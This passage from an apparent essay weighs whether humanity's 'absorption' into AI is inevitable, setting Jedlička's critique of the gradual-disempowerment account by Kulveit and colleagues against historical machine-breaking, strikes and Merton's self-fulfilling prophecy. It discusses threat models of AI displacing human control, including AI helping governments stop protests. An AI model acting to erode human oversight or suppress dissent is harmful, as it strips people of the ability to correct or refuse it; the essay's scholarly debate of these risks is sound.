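Calling absorption the next major transition can make it sound like something people can only wait for. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a similar complaint about gradual disempowerment in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that Kulveit and colleagues let technology drive events while people mostly look on. In their account, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and none leads people to slow down or change course.

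People have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Countries also regulate AI differently, so Jedlička expects several paths instead of one worldwide slide.

The charge is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues say little about how organised resistance might develop, and suggest that AI could help governments stop protests before they have any effect. But they say people can still intervene, and propose human oversight of important decisions, taxes on AI revenue and measurements of how much influence people have lost. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Jedlička's examples do not supply one, since he accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking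 were often short-lived. A country that limits AI may also fall behind one that does not.

The charge applies more strongly to Estep, who tells people to decide how, and no longer whether, to merge with AI. Estep dismisses the question of whether to merge too soon, because people could stop at many points between using AI and merging with it. Shi likewise argues that the degrees of integration between a person and an AI do not form a fixed sequence.

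The history of life is no better evidence that absorption is inevitable. Most bacteria never joined a larger organism. Unlike bacteria, people can also change some of the conditions that determine what spreads, such as who may copy an AI system.

People's beliefs about the outcome could also affect it. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a solvent bank that fails because its customers think it is about to fail and withdraw their money. If people come to see their absorption into machine culture as the next step in evolution, they may not bother to keep the skills, laws and institutions that would let them refuse. Or the idea could alarm them enough to protect these while they still can.
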